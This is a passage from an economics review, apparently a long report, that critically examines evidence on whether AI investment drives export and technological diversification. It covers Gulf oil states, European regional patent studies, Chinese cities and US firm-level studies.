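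- **Product effects.** Some products, such as smartphones after 2007, spread to many exporters at once. A separate effect for each product in each period keeps AI from getting the credit.

A comparison of 80 countries and 5,000 products over two separate five-year periods would have up to 800,000 observations, but only 160 values of total AI investment, one per country per period. Treating the observations as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of the results. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by country.

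A more informative version would treat each field of AI separately. Researchers would first list the products that each field should help, such as processed food for agricultural AI. They could then check whether a country that invested in agricultural AI entered food products more often than unrelated ones in the same years. This comparison would remove the effect of anything that affects the whole country equally, including its income and its government's reforms.

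Finally, researchers have to test the regression on years they didn't use to estimate it, because adding even a useless variable nearly always improves the fit to the data used for estimation. They could estimate the regression on 2013 to 2018 and forecast entries from 2018 to 2023, once with AI investment and once without. They should also test whether new exports predict later AI investment.

Published studies cover parts of this test, but none covers all of it. Mishra and colleagues relate investment to later exports but don't test entry into new products or forecast unseen years. Ghazy doesn't establish the order of events in time. Moon and colleagues come closest, with two separate periods, a measure of relatedness and controls for income and complexity. But their outcome is AI hardware instead of other products, their predictors don't include AI investment, and they describe their results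 as exploratory, not a test of forecasting. Studies that link AI patents to national growth don't show diversification either, since an economy can grow without entering new products.

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Two oil exporters, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, plan large investments in AI as part of their diversification policies. The UAE launched a national AI strategy in 2017. Its investment company MGX, founded in 2024, aims to manage up to 100 billion dollars of AI assets, according to the IMF. *IMF Commends Saudi Arabia's AI Leadership, Projects 6% GDP Boost*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Saudi Arabia announced a plan in June 2026 to invest 100 billion dollars in AI infrastructure through its company HUMAIN.

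The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both become less dependent on oil. In the UAE, the share of output that doesn't come from oil and gas rose from 71 percent in 2010 to 75.5 percent in 2024. Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy grew by 4.5 percent in 2024 and 4.2 percent in 2025. Oil and oil products made up 77 percent of Saudi exports in the IMF's 2025 report and 69 percent in its 2026 report. Prasad and colleagues single out the Gulf states as successful diversifiers among the more than 40 commodity-dependent countries in their index.

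Non-oil shares of GDP are a poor measure of diversification, though, because they rise when oil output falls. Production cuts reduced Saudi oil output by 4.4 percent in 2024, which raised the non-oil share regardless of whether new industries grew. The share also depends on how statisticians calculate GDP. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia adopted a new method that raised the non-oil share of its economy from 72 to 76 percent. This revision was almost as large as the change in the UAE's non-oil share over 14 years.

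The fall in oil's share of Saudi exports has the same problem. If oil earns 77 of every 100 dollars of exports, its share drops to 69 percent whether oil revenue falls by a third and other exports stay the same, or oil revenue stays the same and other exports grow by half. Both changes probably contributed, since Saudi Arabia was earning less from oil and its non-oil exports were 13.4 percent higher in early 2025 than a year before.

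The kind of growth also matters. Retail, hospitality and construction led the Saudi expansion in 2024, and the IMF's *Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC)* (2025) attributes the Gulf's strong non-oil activity to domestic demand and reforms. This looks like the spending effect in Corden and Neary's model, in which shops and builders do well but the country doesn't necessarily gain anything new to sell abroad. Tourism is an exception, because foreign visitors' spending counts as exports. It grew by double digits in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, according to Arab News' *GCC outlook strengthens with 3.3% growth forecast for 2025, IMF says*, and Saudi Arabia earned 13.3 billion dollars more from travelers in 2024 than its residents spent abroad. Although hotels can use AI, it isn't the reason tourists come.

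IMF economists have not yet measured any contribution from AI to growth in the UAE. They estimated that productivity, meaning growth that more workers and more capital don't explain, accounted for about a third of growth outside oil and gas overall and was the largest contributor from 2021 to 2023. Those years include the recovery from the pandemic, when businesses put idle staff and buildings back to use, which could explain the productivity gains without AI.

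The economists then looked for the causes of productivity growth. Foreign direct investment was strongly linked to it. When this investment rose by 1 percent of GDP, non-oil productivity rose by about 1.6 percent, with the largest effect after two years. More advanced manufacturing and business-friendly regulation also mattered. The economists didn't test AI, but they say it could raise productivity in future, partly by attracting more foreign investment.

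The estimate for Saudi Arabia is also a forecast. The IMF expects AI to raise the country's output by around 6 percent over time, and the Saudi Ministry of Finance (2026) gives the period as a decade. That is about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, which could come from existing sectors rather than new ones.

*The Artificial Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a study of the profits of Gulf companies, concludes that targeted support for AI can promote successful diversification. But companies' profits can rise without the country diversifying. An oil company that uses AI to find cheaper places to drill will earn more, and the country will depend on oil as much as before. The study also covers only large strategic companies and the first phase of the policy.

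The Gulf's weak point may be a shortage of AI talent. In the Global AI Index, Saudi Arabia scores 100 out of 100 for its operating environment but 4.5 for talent, and the UAE scores 79 for infrastructure but 2.7 for talent. If new industries depend on local engineers who adapt AI to their own businesses, data centers alone won't create those industries. But the UAE has the world's highest share of people using AI, so if diversification depends on adoption, it should show up there early.

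Any effects of AI investment on diversification would be hard to see in the 2026 figures because war in the Middle East has disrupted Gulf trade. The IMF expects Saudi non-oil growth to slow to 2.6 percent this year. It also expects the UAE's economy to shrink slightly, mainly because of weaker activity outside oil and gas, according to People Matters. Neither this weaker outlook nor the earlier growth shows whether AI policy worked.

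A fairer test would be to compare the UAE with other oil exporters that had similar exports and incomes before 2017. If the UAE then added more new exports than they did, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of whatever changed in the UAE after that year. But the UAE also loosened business rules, attracted foreign companies and built up tourism in the same period, so the estimate would include the effects of all those policies. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare new exports from industries that adopted it with those from industries in the same country that didn't.

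## Comparisons across cities and regions within countries

Two German regions share a currency, a patent law, trade agreements and a national AI strategy, so none of these can explain why one enters more new fields than the other. Comparing regions within a country therefore involves fewer confounders than comparing countries. Researchers also have more places to study. Europe alone has about 300 regions, while Mishra and colleagues studied 80 countries.

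Regional comparisons have their own weakness, because people and companies move easily within a country. Suppose AI companies in Munich hire 500 engineers away from Dresden. Munich then enters new fields, and Dresden enters fewer than it would have. Comparing the two cities would show a large benefit from AI even if Germany as a whole gained nothing. The comparison could also understate the benefit if companies in Dresden learn from Munich's AI firms, because both cities would then gain.

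### Patents in place of exports

Few countries publish detailed export figures for each region, so most regional research measures diversification with patents. A patent lists the inventors' addresses and the technologies involved, so researchers can count each region's patents in each technology and apply the RCA formula to those counts instead of exports.

Rocchetta, Iori and colleagues (2026), in *Technological diversification and the growth of regions*, argue that new technologies usually come before new products, because companies have to explore technologies before they can produce anything with them. If so, patents give an early sign of diversification. But places usually diversify more in technology than in products, so a new patent field often doesn't lead to a new export. Patents also miss inventions that companies keep secret, and are rare in tourism and farming, where many poorer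 regions might diversify.

Rocchetta and colleagues also find that growth in European regions depends on the kind of technological diversification. When a region's inventors combined more closely related technologies, employment grew faster for a short time, but GDP grew more slowly. When they combined technologies that people had rarely put together before, GDP growth rose for a long time and employment didn't change. If AI helps inventors reach beyond what their region already knows, the economic gains could be larger than one would expect from patent counts.

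### AI and other patents in 302 European regions

D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026), in *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, asked whether regions with more AI patents go on to patent more in other technologies, and whether they depend less on their existing strengths. They divided 1986 to 2021 into nine four-year periods and counted patented inventions in 302 regions and 670 technology classes. An invention counts for a region if one of its inventors lives there. They left AI patents out of these counts so that AI patenting would not be used to predict itself.

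To find the AI patents, they started with 35 known AI terms and expanded the list to 221 by searching scientific papers. They used the list to pick 17,902 patent filings that are clearly about AI, and drew another 35,000 at random from filings with no apparent link to it. They then took a language model already trained on more than 100 million patent publications, trained it further on these examples, and used it to sort about 6.2 million candidate filings. In a test, the model recognized 94 percent of the AI filings and wrongly labeled 2 percent of the others as AI, though the test contained few borderline cases.

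The study's broad definition of AI includes robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, and the robot maker Fanuc is among the companies with the most AI patents. A region with a lot of "AI knowledge" may therefore be strong mainly in factory automation.

D'Alessandro and colleagues measured local AI knowledge by adding up a region's AI patents over time, giving older ones less weight. They measured relatedness as a percentage. If ten classes are related to batteries and a region specializes in five, its relatedness to batteries is 50%. The average is 24%.

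The model estimates how many patents a region produces in each class, based on the region's relatedness to that class and its AI knowledge in the previous period. It has fixed effects for regions, technologies and periods, so the estimates show whether a region patents more than usual after its AI knowledge has grown more than usual. It also controls for income per person, population density, the share of industrial jobs, the average number of claims per patent in each class, and whether the region already specialized in the class.

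| | Coefficient | Standard error | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.0240 | 0.0012 | 10 points more go with 27 percent more patents |
| Local AI knowledge | 0.206 | 0.035 | Twice as much goes with 15 percent more patents |
| The two multiplied together | −0.00184 | 0.0006 | Each matters less where the other is high |

The first two readings are for a region with average AI knowledge and a class of average relatedness.

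The study's 1.5 million observations contain only 2,199 values of AI knowledge, one for each region in each period, so D'Alessandro and colleagues cluster the standard errors by region.

### Why a negative interaction means less dependence on existing strengths

The third coefficient is the interaction, and it is easiest to understand with numbers. Take one region with about 2 AI patents and another with about 130, which are one standard deviation below and above the average. For each, take a distant technology with a relatedness of 8 and a close one with a relatedness of 41. If an average region produces 10 patents in an average class, the model implies the following numbers, with everything else equal:

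| | Distant technology | Close technology | Close ÷ distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Region with about 2 AI patents** | 4.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| **Region with about 130 AI patents** | 10.7 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The region with few AI patents produces 2.5 times as many patents in the close technology as in the distant one. For the region with many AI patents, the ratio is 2.0, so its output depends less on its existing knowledge.

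The difference is modest, and AI-rich regions in this model still patent far more in technologies close to what they already know. Even in the region with the most AI knowledge in the data, 10 more points of relatedness would be associated with about 16 percent more patents. In absolute numbers, the close technology also gains more from AI, about 10 patents compared with 6 or 7 for the distant one.

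For diversification, the interaction matters more than the large coefficient on AI knowledge, because only the interaction changes a region's mix of technologies. If doubling a region's AI knowledge raised its patents by 15 percent in every class, the region would be more inventive, but its mix would stay the same and it would gain no new specializations. In the two-technology example, the distant technology's share of patents rises from 29 to 34 percent as the region's AI patents increase from about 2 to about 130.

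D'Alessandro and colleagues also don't measure whether a region starts to specialize in something new. Their outcome is the number of patents, so 50 more engine patents in Stuttgart count as much as 50 patents in a field where Stuttgart had none. They don't measure whether anyone produced or exported the patented inventions either.

### How well the result holds up

D'Alessandro and colleagues re-estimated the model in many ways. The table shows the coefficients on AI knowledge and on the interaction in the most informative versions:

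| Version | AI knowledge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.206 | −0.0018 |
| Without the 20 classes where AI patents are most common | 0.211 | −0.0018 |
| Controlling for research spending and high-tech jobs | 0.184 | −0.0029 |
| Without information-technology patents, controlling for local knowledge of that field | 0.138 | −0.0013 |
| Only the most cited 5 percent of patents | 0.258 | −0.0035 |
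| 1986–2005 | 0.197 | −0.0025 |
| 1986–2005, without information-technology patents and with all controls | 0.073 (not significant) | −0.0023 (not significant) |
| 2006–2021 | 0.206 | −0.0040 |
| 2006–2021, without information-technology patents and with all controls | 0.233 | −0.0025 |

The result holds without the 20 classes where AI patents are most common, so it doesn't come only from fields close to AI. Information technology explains part of it. When D'Alessandro and colleagues removed information-technology patents and controlled for a region's knowledge of the field, the AI coefficient fell by a third.

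In the early years, 1986–2005, neither coefficient is significant with all the controls. D'Alessandro and colleagues take this to mean that AI was not yet distinct from information technology in general. That seems right for AI knowledge, whose coefficient falls by more than half. But the interaction's coefficient hardly changes in size, and it loses significance because its standard error almost doubles, partly due to missing data for many regions in those years.

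General research strength is the more serious problem. If a carmaker opens a research center, the region may first gain AI patents for driver assistance and later patents for brakes and batteries, even though AI didn't lead to the brake patents. The fixed effects don't remove this problem because the research center is a change within the region over time. National changes, such as Poland's entry into the European Union in 2004, can cause the same problem because the model has no separate effect for each country in each period. This removes much of the advantage of comparing regions under the same institutions. Controlling for research spending helps, but many regions have no figures for it.

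Research strength could also produce the interaction. A region with large universities and many companies can probably work in distant fields whether or not it has AI. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that countries depend less on relatedness as they develop. D'Alessandro and colleagues could test this explanation by adding an interaction between relatedness and a region's total patents, but none of their checks does so. If adding it made the AI interaction disappear, AI would be only a marker of a strong research region.

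Researchers could also give each region a separate effect in each period, which would fully control for its general research strength. The model could then no longer estimate the coefficient on AI knowledge, but it could still estimate the interaction, which is what matters for diversification.

D'Alessandro and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the additional patents. They measure AI knowledge one period before the patents, but a common cause could still explain both. Their data end in 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

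### AI firms in 194 Chinese cities

In *The impact of artificial intelligence industry agglomeration on economic complexity*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) studied 194 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. They gave each city a complexity score, the average complexity of the products it exports, weighted by export value.

One study uses the addresses of 2.5 million AI companies from a Chinese business-information website. The number is so high that its definition of an AI company must be very loose. The study checks whether the companies in each city are closer together than they would be if they had chosen their locations at random. The resulting index measures clustering, not the amount of AI investment in a city.

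Cities had higher complexity scores in years when their AI companies were more clustered. The coefficient is 0.0435, with a standard error of 0.0173, after controlling for manufacturing, finance, foreign investment, roads and anything constant about a city. The link was strongest in central China (0.090) and weaker in the east (0.028), which Yang and colleagues attribute to overcrowding there. They conclude that clusters have almost no effect in the west, but that estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.09, and the upper end is roughly equal to the estimate for central China.

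A city's complexity score, like a country's, can rise without diversification. Suppose a city earns half of its export revenue from shirts, with a complexity of 0.2, and half from phones, with a complexity of 0.8. Its score is the weighted average, 0.5. If phones grow to 80 percent of exports, the score rises to 0.68, even though the city exports no new products and depends more on one of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested three ways in which a cluster might help a city:

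- **People.** Cities with more clustered AI companies had a higher proportion of college students in the labor market. When the model includes this proportion, the coefficient on clustering falls from 0.0435 to 0.0356.
- **Knowledge.** They also scored higher on an index of innovation and entrepreneurship. Including this index lowers the coefficient from 0.0442 to 0.0292, in a sample that leaves out the four largest municipalities.
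- **Shared inputs.** Clustering had no significant link to the quality of the parts and materials that companies buy, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to fierce price competition.

The first two results fit the idea that AI companies and their neighbors learn from each other. But a city with good universities would attract AI companies and also export more complex goods, so its students could explain both.

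Complex cities may attract AI companies, so Yang and colleagues try to correct for this with instrumental variables, which should affect exports only through AI clusters. They use how hilly a city's land is, together with either its population density in 1984 or whether it had a railroad in 1933. With these instruments, the coefficient rises to 0.53 or 0.72, 12 to 16 times its earlier value.

These instruments aren't convincing. A flat city on an old railroad line has advantages for every kind of industry, so the instruments probably affect exports in ways other than through AI. They also don't change over time, so the estimate has to compare different cities rather than each city with its own past. The huge increase in the coefficient more likely reflects these problems than a large effect of AI.

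### Green technology

Cicerone, Faggian and colleagues (2022), in *Regional artificial intelligence and the geography of environmental technologies*, come closer to measuring entry. They studied whether regions in the 28 countries then in the European Union specialized in each of 69 classes of green technology from 1982 to 2017. Their regions are smaller than those of D'Alessandro and colleagues. Some inventions count as both AI and green technology, such as an irrigation system that uses AI to predict how much water crops need.

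Overall, regions with more AI knowledge were less likely to specialize in green technologies afterwards. AI helped only regions that had already specialized in a given green technology, and it reduced the chance that other regions would specialize in it. Those other regions matter for diversification, since only they can enter a technology that is new to them. Cicerone and colleagues suggest that AI needs a lot of data to become a new method of invention, and that only regions with experience in a green technology have enough.

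Part of the negative effect could be arithmetic, as with the fish exporter that found oil. If wind turbines make up 4 percent of all patents, a region with 5 wind-turbine patents out of 100 counts as specialized in them. If the region then adds 30 AI patents, its wind-turbine share falls to 3.8 percent and it no longer counts as specialized, though it has lost no wind-turbine patents.

The two European studies seem to contradict each other. In a further check, D'Alessandro and colleagues found that existing specialization in a technology matters less in regions with a lot of AI knowledge, while Cicerone and colleagues found that AI helps only regions that are already specialized. Both could be right, because they measure different things. If a region goes from one patent in a field to two, its patents have doubled, but it may need six to count as specialized. AI could help regions try distant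 fields without making them good enough to specialize there. The studies also define AI differently, which could explain the disagreement, or green technology may be unusual.

### Which way the arrow runs

Regions develop AI from knowledge they already have. Xiao and Boschma (2022), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence in European regions*, studied patents from 233 regions between 1994 and 2017. They found that information and communication technologies are a major source of knowledge for AI inventions and have become more important over time. Regions with a strong base in these technologies were more likely to invent in AI, and this mattered most for regions that had only recently caught up. The Regional Studies Association describes a similar pattern today, with most AI patent applications coming from a small group of regions in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and northern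 Italy.

Leusin, Jindra and Hain's *Breakthrough or break-in*, a later version of their work, traced AI patents from 1974 to 2018 in four leading countries: the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. These countries also developed AI mostly in fields where they already had an advantage, and increasingly so as they gained experience. Advantages in AI that they gained without such a base didn't last long. A government that pays for AI research in a region without related industries may therefore get neither lasting AI expertise nor new industries.

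There is better evidence that existing strengths lead to AI than that AI leads to new ones. The evidence that existing strengths lead to AI comes from both regions and countries, and it agrees with what Moon and colleagues found for exports of AI hardware. On whether AI leads to new strengths, D'Alessandro and colleagues find more patents but don't test for new specializations, Yang and colleagues find more complex exports but not necessarily new ones, and Cicerone and colleagues find that AI lowers the chance of entering green technologies. Both effects could still occur together. For example, a region strong in electronics might develop AI, then use it to improve its medical devices.

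No study here uses the same data to estimate both whether regions enter more fields after their AI knowledge grows and whether their AI knowledge grows after they enter more fields. Researchers could estimate both with a panel vector autoregression, which Rocchetta and colleagues used to study growth. This method lets each variable depend on the earlier values of all the others. The variables would be AI patents, new specializations, and total patents, which are needed so that a region's general research strength isn't mistaken for an effect of AI.

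## Firms and industries: new products, exports and spillovers

A region can build up AI patents for years without anyone there making a new product. Companies turn inventions into products, so company data measure diversification more directly than patent counts do. Still, a company's new business doesn't always diversify its country. If a German carmaker starts making batteries, it enters an industry Germany already had. If it builds the battery plant in Hungary, the plant's exports will count as Hungary's.

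### AI staff and new products before ChatGPT

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured AI investment at US listed companies by the share of employees with AI skills, which captures in-house spending that startup-funding figures miss. The data cover 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

To find AI workers, they scored each skill in 180 million job advertisements by how often it appeared with machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. "Deep learning" scores high because employers who ask for it usually ask for one of those three as well. They then searched the résumés of 535 million people for the highest-scoring skills, and counted someone as an AI worker if one of these skills appeared in the job title, the job description, or a patent, publication or award from that job.

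Among 1,052 companies outside the technology sector, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI workers was associated with about 19.5 percent more sales growth and 18 percent more employment growth over eight years. The comparison controls for each company's industry and for its size, age, cash and local labor market in 2010.

The companies that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years after they hired AI staff. This is evidence against the explanation that fast-growing companies just had more money for AI staff. AI hiring between 2010 and 2015 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2020.

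As a further check, Babina and colleagues used an instrument based on where each company recruited before AI staff were in demand. Some universities had many AI researchers by 2009 and went on to produce many AI graduates, so companies that already hired from them could find AI staff more easily. The instrument is the share of a company's scientists and engineers in 2010 who came from these universities.

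Graduates of these universities may have other skills that help a company grow, so Babina and colleagues also controlled for hiring from universities strong in computer science and from the top ten universities overall. Companies that scored high on the instrument had not grown faster before 2010, which supports its use.

The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI staff, with standard errors in brackets. In the first three rows, 0.1 means roughly 10 percent.

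| Outcome, 2010–2018 | Direct comparison | With the university instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.195 (0.069) | 0.317 (0.152) |
| Trademarks | 0.134 (0.078) | 0.648 (0.278) |
| Product patents | 0.239 (0.031) | 0.430 (0.238) |
| Change in the mix of products | 0.059 (0.038) | 0.314 (0.325) |

Companies register trademarks when they are ready to sell something new, so these results suggest that AI helped companies launch products. But a bank can launch a savings account under a new name and register a trademark for it without entering another sector. Product patents also cover improvements to old products as well as new products.

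The measure in the last row is the closest to diversification, and its estimates are not statistically significant. It compares the words in a company's product descriptions, taken from its annual filings, from one year to the next. The change is expressed as an angle, which is zero if the words stay the same and 90 degrees if all of them change. Suppose a filing lists tractors and harvesters, and the next one adds drones. In a simple version of the measure, the angle is about 35 degrees. If the company adds nothing but starts calling its harvesters "combines", the angle is 60 degrees. A measure this noisy could miss a real effect, so the result leaves open whether AI took companies into new lines of business.

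Babina and colleagues found no link between AI staff and sales per worker, total factor productivity or patents on production processes. The companies grew by selling more, with proportionally more workers and higher costs. Among the smallest third of companies, AI investment had no effect on sales with the controls included, while in the other two thirds the effect was 18 to 20 percent.

### Newer studies of companies that adopt AI

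Company studies can disagree because their data record different things. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes inventing AI from using it, and building it in-house from buying it. A study that searches résumés for AI staff may miss a company that buys all its AI.

*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) tracks companies' patenting before and after they installed AI products and compares it with patenting at companies that had not adopted AI. Adopters went on to file more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. A larger share of the new patents built on technologies the company already had. Another version of the paper adds that the patents spanned technology classes that were further apart.

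A company can improve its existing products and branch into new fields at the same time. A maker of medical scanners, for example, might file eight patents that refine its scanners and two that combine scanning with robotics. European regions showed a similar pattern. The gains were larger at companies with a narrow range of business, which have the most room to diversify. But patents don't show whether any of these companies started selling in a new industry. Companies with several lines of business report them separately in their annual accounts, so researchers could check whether AI adopters added lines that other companies did not.

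Morse and Nain (2026) partly disagree with Babina and colleagues. They found that what they call AI-absorbing innovation raised output and employment through better production processes as well as new products. Process improvements lower the cost of producing the same goods, so if they account for much of the growth, less of it comes from diversification.

Executives' reports are mixed. In a survey described in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the gains from AI seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. The productivity gains executives perceived were also larger than the measured gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though executives on average expected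 it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Few companies are therefore likely to have moved into new industries because of generative AI so far.

### Exporting more, or exporting something new

Exports can grow because companies sell more of the same goods (the intensive margin) or because they start selling new ones (the extensive margin). Most studies of AI and exports measure only the intensive margin.

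*Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics* (Gozen, Gunes and Karaca, 2025), a brief from Britain's Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, compared US companies that employed AI workers with companies that didn't, matched by industry, year, size, age, profit margin and market value relative to assets. Those with AI workers had 18.6 percent higher sales, and the difference lasted at least five years. It was mainly in domestic sales for small companies and in foreign sales for large ones.

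Gozen and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and the figure for exporters is unclear. In one place they write that the gain is 25 percent larger for exporters, which would make it about 23 percent. In another they describe a gain of 26 percent on top of the general one, which would put the total above 40 percent.

Gozen and colleagues also use Babina and colleagues' data on AI staff, so their study isn't independent confirmation of the earlier results. Unlike Babina and colleagues, they find that the gain shrinks as companies get larger. This may be because they compare companies with and without AI workers, while Babina and colleagues measure how much the share of AI workers grew. A small company with its first two AI specialists may look very different from a similar company with none, even if small changes in the share make little difference. Neither study shows whether exporters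 sold new goods abroad or more of their old ones.

*Research on the impact of artificial intelligence on the export technological complexity* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how sophisticated companies' exports are, using data on 870 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2014 to 2021. Each product gets a score based on the income of the countries that specialize in it. Suppose two countries export shirts. One has an income of 2,000 dollars per person, and shirts make up 10 percent of its exports. The other has an income of 20,000 dollars per person, and shirts make up 2.5 percent. The first country's share is four times as large, so its income gets four times the weight, and the score for shirts is 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 5,600. The study then raises or lowers each score according to the product's price, and averages the scores of everything a company exports.

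One study found that companies with more "AI" had more sophisticated exports (coefficient 0.106, standard error 0.015). But it measures AI by the value of a company's machinery per employee, so a textile mill would count as adopting AI if it bought ordinary looms, but not if it ran AI software on its old ones. The study's check on this measure uses the total value of machinery, which has the same flaw. The paper also describes its regression inconsistently, in one place as controlling for permanent differences between companies and in another as controlling only for differences between industries. If the second description is right, the result could simply mean that companies with a lot of machinery make more advanced goods.

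The score, like the scores of Chinese cities, can rise without any new product. Lin and colleagues could have measured diversification directly by counting the products each company exported for the first time, because the customs records they used list each product a company exports.

Another study of Chinese manufacturers, Zhang and Deng's *How can artificial intelligence boost firms' exports* (2023), found that industrial robots generally lowered the value of companies' exports, except in high-tech industries. Zhang and Deng attribute the decline to robots replacing workers, an effect they estimate outweighed the gain in productivity. Both results can be true if companies export less but shift toward advanced goods. Neither study provides much evidence about AI software.

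### Benefits that pass between companies

AI investment by one company could help others diversify through spillovers, which studies of single companies miss. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, try to measure these spillovers by following AI workers who change jobs. They used 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 listed companies hired their AI staff from.

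For each company that hired AI workers, they calculated the average share of staff working on AI at those workers' previous employers. Suppose a company hires ten AI workers, eight from an employer where 5 percent of the staff work on AI and two from an employer where 1 percent do. Its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent. They then tested whether companies with higher scores sold more than others with the same materials, capital, and numbers of AI and other workers.

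The effect is positive but small. The coefficient is about 0.005, so doubling the score goes with about 0.35 percent more sales. Estimates for information technology in general are four to six times as large. But AI workers are only about 0.2 percent of the workforce, compared with about 2 percent for IT workers, so Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times as large relative to the number of workers.

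Some of this may not be a spillover, because employers may be paying for what their new staff know. A worker who learned a lot at a leading AI company can ask for a higher salary, and the regression counts AI workers without accounting for their pay. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers between 200 million and 500 million dollars.

Spillovers are also hard to distinguish from common shocks, which affect many companies at once. Suppose cloud computing gets cheaper, and online retailers respond by hiring AI staff from one another and selling more. Retailers that hired from AI-heavy rivals would do well even if no company learned from another. If knowledge does spread through hiring, a retailer that hired from AI-heavy companies should do better in the same year than a similar retailer that hired from other companies.

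The regression makes only part of this comparison. It controls for shocks that affect all companies in a given year and for lasting differences between industries, but not for a shock that hits one industry in one year, as in the retail example. Wang and colleagues also don't control for permanent differences between companies, because each company keeps hiring from much the same places, which leaves little change over time to study. As a result, they mostly compare one company with another, and a well-run company may both sell more and attract people from the best AI employers.

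Wang and colleagues try to solve this with two instruments. One is how strictly the states a company hires from enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. The other is how much AI experience the company's hiring sources gained from their own recruits. The estimated effect is still positive with either instrument, but it is larger than in the main regression, and Wang and colleagues interpret only its sign. They also find no link between the instruments and sales at companies that never hired AI workers from elsewhere. This check is weak support, because the instruments are averages over a company's hiring sources, and these companies have none.

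The study's main claim is that AI workers bring the most benefit when they come from "flat" companies with few layers of management. When the regression includes flatness, the original AI score is no longer statistically significant. But Wang and colleagues measure flatness as employees divided by management levels, with a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a 60-person startup with three levels scores 20. Unless the regression controls for the size of the source companies, the measure mostly picks out large employers.

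Mass layoffs could provide a better test. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division, for reasons that had little to do with the companies that later hired those people. Researchers could compare the companies that hired them with others in the same industry that tried to hire and failed. To learn about diversification, they would also have to check whether the new employers were in other industries and launched new products afterwards. Wang and colleagues measure sales, so the spillover they find could come entirely from companies getting better at their existing business.

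### From companies to industries

Spillovers can also be negative. Suppose two retailers each sell 100 million dollars' worth of goods. One adopts AI and grows to 120 million by taking customers from the other, which shrinks to 80 million. A study comparing companies would show a large gain from AI, although the industry's total sales haven't changed.

Babina and colleagues compared industries to check whether AI investment only moved customers between rivals. Among listed companies, sales grew about 17 percent more in industries where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more, so the gains didn't come only from rivals in the same industry. The gain was smaller but still significant in census data that include unlisted companies. The comparison can't rule out that AI-using industries took business from other industries. Sales also became more concentrated in the largest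 companies, which matters for countries where a few companies already dominate exports.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compared growth in AI-intensive US industries with growth in the rest, both through 2021 and in 2022 and 2023. They classed a sector as AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter for AI use, which in 2022 meant only that at least about 7 percent of its companies had used or tested AI. Productivity grew faster in the AI-intensive sectors, but the result weakened when they changed the date from which they counted AI as widespread.

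The AI-intensive sectors, which include information, professional services and company head offices, were also suited to remote work. Anything else that changed for them after 2021 would look like an effect of AI. Two years of data on such broad sectors can't separate AI's effects from those of other changes, and the data show no sign of new industries.

### What the US boom has and has not changed

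The United States receives most of the world's private AI investment, so any effect on a whole economy should show up there early. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reviews the evidence up to June 2026. Investment in data centers has climbed sharply and adoption is spreading quickly, though most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on the labor market look small and mixed. Effects on productivity also look small, and the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think large, lasting gains are likely.

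Industry data show a similar pattern. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth. However, a few industries produced most of the national productivity gain since late 2022, and AI adoption explains little of that gain. The clearest gains are in individual businesses, and Syverson finds a few case studies of these convincing.

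Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) disagree with Carollo and colleagues, estimating in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI already has a material effect on official US productivity figures. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. Bontadini's group credits software products and software research with half of a 2 percent growth rate, and software includes far more than AI. Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, which companies have used for only a few years.

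US data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT came out, and technology investment as a whole grew by 50 percent, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. But total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many kinds of investment outside technology, software and research fell relative to GDP.

This is what we would expect if data centers were crowding out factories by taking workers and power, like the booming sector in Corden and Neary's model. Prices also fit this explanation. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other goods that data centers need have risen in price enough to raise overall inflation. Companies that make laptops or cars pay these higher prices too.

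But other investment could have fallen relative to GDP without AI. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it less attractive to borrow for new projects. Remote work and online shopping reduced the need for new offices and shops. Other investment can also grow while its share of GDP falls. If GDP grows from 100 to 118 and total investment stays at 14 percent of GDP, total investment rises from 14 to about 16.5. If technology investment grows from 4 to 6 over the same period, other investment grows from 10 to about 10.5, but its share of GDP drops from 10 to 8.9 percent.

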